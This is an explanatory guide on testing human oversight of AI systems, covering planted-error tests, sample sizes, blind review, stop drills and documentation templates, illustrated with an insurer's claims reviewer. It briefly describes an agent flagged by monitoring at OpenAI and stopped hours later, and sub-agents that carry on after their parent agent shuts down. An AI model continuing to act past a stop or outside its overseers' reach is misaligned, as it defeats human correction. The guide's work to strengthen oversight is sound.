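Planted errors can help keep a reviewer alert, but using them to measure how well the reviewer catches mistakes requires stricter rules. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, suggests inserting invented failures, outputs known to be bad, or replays of near misses into the work that people approve. An organisation could run the test as follows.

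1. List the errors that matter, using complaints, incident reports and faults from past updates. The insurer with the household claims system should plant more wrongly refused flood claims than misspelt addresses.
2. Write realistic examples of each. Two experts who did not write them should confirm that each is wrong and that the overseer has the information to discover it.
3. Mix them into ordinary work at random times and at a known, low rate. Separate software must stop any that she misses from taking effect.
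4. Define a catch beforehand. A reviewer who returns a claim because a photograph is blurred has not caught the wrong policy limit. The record should also show whether she opened the evidence that would have revealed the error.
5. Count false overrides in the same sessions, including on some correct decisions that look suspicious. Somebody else has to judge whether each override was right.
6. Record the time from the error's appearance until the system has actually stopped or somebody has reversed its action.
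7. Split the results by type of error and by time on shift.
8. Repeat part of the test with ample time. Reid and colleagues recommend comparing what people catch under normal load with what they find when they have enough time and resources.

The last comparison helps to distinguish a lack of time from a lack of ability. If a reviewer catches 45 of 50 errors when she has plenty of time but only 30 of a similar 50 on a working day, she probably needs a smaller caseload more than further training.

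Recording which evidence a reviewer opened shows whether she missed an error because she didn't check the relevant evidence or because she checked it and didn't recognise the error. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer that could look up figures in company accounts, one line at a time, to check drafts with planted errors. The only errors it missed were in lines it had not checked. The experiment involved no people, but if a human reviewer's results show the same pattern, training her to recognise errors will achieve little, because she already recognises the ones she looks at.

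### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose the insurer's reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors. The best estimate of her catch rate is 80%, but with only 50 errors, the 95% confidence interval (Wilson) runs from about 67% to 89%. She may miss anywhere from about one error in nine to one in three.

| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
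| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% |

Telling an 80% catch rate from a 90% one takes more planted errors than most managers would expect. Tests are usually designed to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists. By that convention, the insurer needs about 110 planted errors to show that an overseer who truly catches 90% of errors beats a fixed standard of 80%. It needs about 200 for each arrangement to compare two, such as an old screen and a new one, because chance affects both results.

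The reviewer opens 107 claims a day. If one claim in 50 contains a planted error, she meets about two planted errors a day, so it takes five working weeks to test her on 50 errors, ten weeks on 110 and nineteen weeks on 200. The insurer could finish sooner by planting more, but people miss a smaller share of errors when errors are common, so the test would overstate how well she normally catches them. Pooling results from several reviewers is better because it measures how well the arrangement works, which is usually what the insurer needs to know, although it reveals little about any one reviewer.

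Splitting the results by error type makes the numbers small again. If the 50 errors include ten wrongly refused flood claims and she catches five, the interval for her catch rate on that type runs from 24% to 76%. That is too wide to prove she has a weakness there, but it is a reason to plant more flood claims.

Measuring the rate of false overrides also takes a large sample, in this case because they are rare. If the overseer wrongly overrides 5 of 500 correct decisions, the rate is 1%, with a confidence interval from about 0.4% to 2.3%. In the earlier net-value example, a difference of that size determined whether the overseer did more good than harm.

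These intervals account only for random variation. If the planted errors are easier to spot than the system's own, a test with 400 of them will give a precise estimate that overstates how often the overseer catches the system's errors.

### Blind second review

A planted-error test covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. For the rest, a second reviewer can examine the same cases without seeing the first reviewer's decisions.

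Suppose two reviewers check the same 2,000 claims. The first finds 30 real errors and the second finds 24, of which 18 are the same. The first reviewer found 18 of the second's 24 errors, which suggests a catch rate of 75%. If that rate holds for all errors, there were about 40 in total, and both reviewers missed four of them. The method needs no planted errors, but it takes the second reviewer about 67 hours at two minutes per claim. The estimated catch rate will also be too high if both reviewers tend to miss the same difficult cases.

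Reviewers may not agree on what an error is. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), people labelled 125 actions by AI agents as risky or not. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With so much disagreement, some apparent false overrides are only differences of opinion. A third person should settle disputed cases by a written rule, and the organisation should report the number of these cases separately. If there are many, it should clarify its rules before judging anyone by them.

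### Stop drills

Overseers have to correct errors as well as notice them. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after the review began. A manager who measured only how fast the reviewer responded would have reported three minutes. Pistillo and colleagues propose adding up all the delays, from the action to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the remedy. A group of agents that takes 1,000 actions an hour would take 2,500 more during a delay of two and a half hours between review and remedy.

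In a stop drill, the overseer faces a realistic fault and has to stop the system. The organisation times the drill until someone confirms from independent records that the system is no longer acting. Some drills should take place at night or while the usual engineer is away. The organisation should prepare for the interruption, for example by having staff ready to decide claims by hand. If stopping the live system would be dangerous, it should use a full test copy instead.

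Confirming a stop matters because the stop can be incomplete. Reid and colleagues describe how an agent that has delegated work can shut down while its sub-agents carry on. A drill should check for sub-agents that are still running and for payments or messages already in a queue. It should also count the actions the system takes while it waits for a person's decision. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), if an agent keeps acting after it asks for a decision on a step, later steps may already depend on that step by the time a person rejects it.

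At least one drill should simulate a flood of alerts. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if an incident produced 5,000 flags and staff reviewed about 50 records a week, the rate Anthropic has reported, clearing the flags would take years. They concede that a company could probably work faster in an emergency, and a drill would show how much faster.

### Comparison with the system alone and with a checker

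The organisation should also use the same cases to measure how the system performs with no overseer and with an automated checker replacing the overseer. The seminar report by Langer and colleagues lists performance with and without oversight among its proposed measures. Past cases with known answers are the safest to use, because nobody has to let live errors through.

Suppose the insurer plants 200 errors. The reviewer catches 160 and the checker catches 170. If the reviewer catches 24 of the 30 that the checker missed, the two together catch 194. If she catches only 6 of those 30, they catch 176, and she has added very little. Her catch rate is 80% in both cases, so the insurer should record which errors each one caught as well as the totals. It should also count the correct decisions each one blocked.

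The comparison should also include how much human work each system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For the systems to reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A buyer who looked only at accuracy could end up paying for about a third more reviewing.

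### Testing staff without telling them

Pistillo and colleagues think that tests with planted errors probably overstate how much reviewers catch in ordinary work, because people may work more carefully when they suspect a test. This is a reason to keep the tests secret, but an employer that deceives its staff may lose their trust. Secrecy also works only once, because reviewers will expect another test after they learn about the first.

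A reasonable compromise is to tell reviewers that planted errors appear all year and how the employer will use the results, and to keep only the timing and content secret. Reviewers probably can't keep up extra effort for months, so their results should drift towards their normal performance, though this is a guess. The employer should consult staff representatives before testing starts and show each reviewer the errors she missed.

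Employers can easily misuse individual reviewers' scores. If two reviewers both have a true catch rate of 80% and each gets 50 planted errors, the numbers they catch will differ by six or more about one time in six. An employer that ranked them by score would be rewarding luck. Pistillo and colleagues cite American clinical laboratories, which must process test samples whose correct results they don't know, alongside patients' samples, or face sanctions. The laboratory is held responsible for a poor result. An employer could follow the same principle by treating a low catch rate first as a fault in the oversight arrangement, rather than in the reviewer.

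Tests can also harm people who aren't part of them. Reviewers who expect planted errors may become suspicious of correct decisions, so the employer should compare how often they wrongly override correct decisions before and during the test. A hospital should never insert a false bleed into a current patient's scan, because a copy might reach the ward. It can instead use old scans with known outcomes in a separate reading list.

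### Recording one arrangement

Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting oversight, with parts for the task layer, the oversight layer and the oversight process. Users choose the layers they are responsible for and can change or omit the suggested details. The table applies the template to the insurer's reviewer, with invented test results.

| Part of the template | Entry for the household claims reviewer |
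|---|---|
| **Task layer** | |
| Task | Settle household claims correctly and promptly. Main risk: customers wrongly lose money |
| AI system | Decides 1,200 claims a day without approval. About 2% are wrong, most often flood claims |
| People | Claims staff, who decide by hand when the system is suspended; customers, who can complain |
| Organisation | The head of claims answers for the system and for the selection of claims for review |
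| **Oversight layer** | |
| Oversight task | Find and correct wrong decisions. Last test: 40 of 50 planted errors caught (67% to 89%); 5 of 500 correct decisions overridden |
| Technology | Software that selects about 107 claims a day. Known weakness: it can leave out a new kind of error |
| Personnel | One reviewer with claims experience, who can change decisions, hold payments and suspend a type of claim |
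| Organisation | An engineer answers within 30 minutes. Disputes go to the board's risk committee |
| **Process** | |
| Monitor | At least two minutes per claim, with the original documents open |
| Assess risk | Judge the loss to this customer and whether other claims may have the same fault |
| Decide | Apply the written claims rules and complete the same short record for acceptance or change |
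| Intervene | Correct, hold or suspend. Last drill: 26 minutes from the reviewer's report to a confirmed halt |

The test results are the most important entries, but the template doesn't require them. Gaube and colleagues left out the item on measurable outcomes of oversight when they filled in the template for a hiring example. The AI system in that example scores recorded job interviews and does worse when the sound is poor or the applicant's first language is not English. The researchers specify who should look for these problems and say that those people should intervene according to their training, duties and discretion. A reader learns how the arrangement should work but not how many unfair scores a hiring manager catches. An auditor should therefore treat an empty outcomes entry as a finding.

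### What nobody can measure yet

Gaube and colleagues list evaluating oversight as an open problem, partly because standard methods may not account for how people, technology and organisations affect one another. For example, a planted-error test can show that a reviewer misses errors in flood claims on Friday afternoons, but it can't easily show how much the screen, the queue or her manager contributes.

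The 2025 Dagstuhl seminar proposed many ways to measure oversight, including the overseer's knowledge and mental workload, the time taken to resolve a problem, and whether people followed the protocol, but it did not set pass marks. Its legal working group observed that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a value judgement, so no experiment can supply one. Following the protocol is a doubtful measure by itself, because a reviewer can complete every step and still miss the error. The technical group said more work is needed on long-term evaluation and on ways to quantify human effort and system-wide risks.

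Unfairness is especially hard to plant. As *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* notes, no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so the organisation has to choose one and then plant an unfair pattern across many cases. It cannot measure a catch rate for errors that nobody has imagined, because it cannot plant them.

### What to do with a poor result

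The organisation should choose its pass mark before the test, or it will be tempted to accept whatever result it gets. It also has to decide whether an uncertain result counts as a pass. If the insurer requires a catch rate of 75%, catching 40 of 50 errors (80%) looks like a pass, but the true rate could be as low as 67%. For errors that do serious harm, the bottom of the confidence interval should be above the pass mark. If the result is unclear, the insurer can restrict the system while it collects more evidence.

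**Moving the person** is the right fix if she can recognise the errors but sees them too late or among too many other cases. The insurer could have her approve large flood payments before they go out, and stop giving her small claims. Sending her more cases may make things worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* shows that when reviewers tire, safety is highest if they are sent only some of the cases.

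If she misses one kind of error even with ample time, the insurer can **narrow the system's permissions**. It could stop the system from deciding flood claims but let it keep deciding the others. Sometimes a fixed rule can catch the error in her place, such as one that blocks any payment above the policy limit.

The insurer should withdraw the system if serious errors get through across its work and no restriction removes enough of them, or if staff would do less harm deciding the claims themselves. If the system performs acceptably alone and the reviewer's wrong overrides do more harm than her catches prevent, the insurer should instead end her role, unless a law requires it, and stop citing her as a safeguard.

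The insurer has to test again after any change it makes, because the old result applies to an arrangement that no longer exists. How often to test after that is an open question, but a system update or a new reviewer is a good reason to retest.
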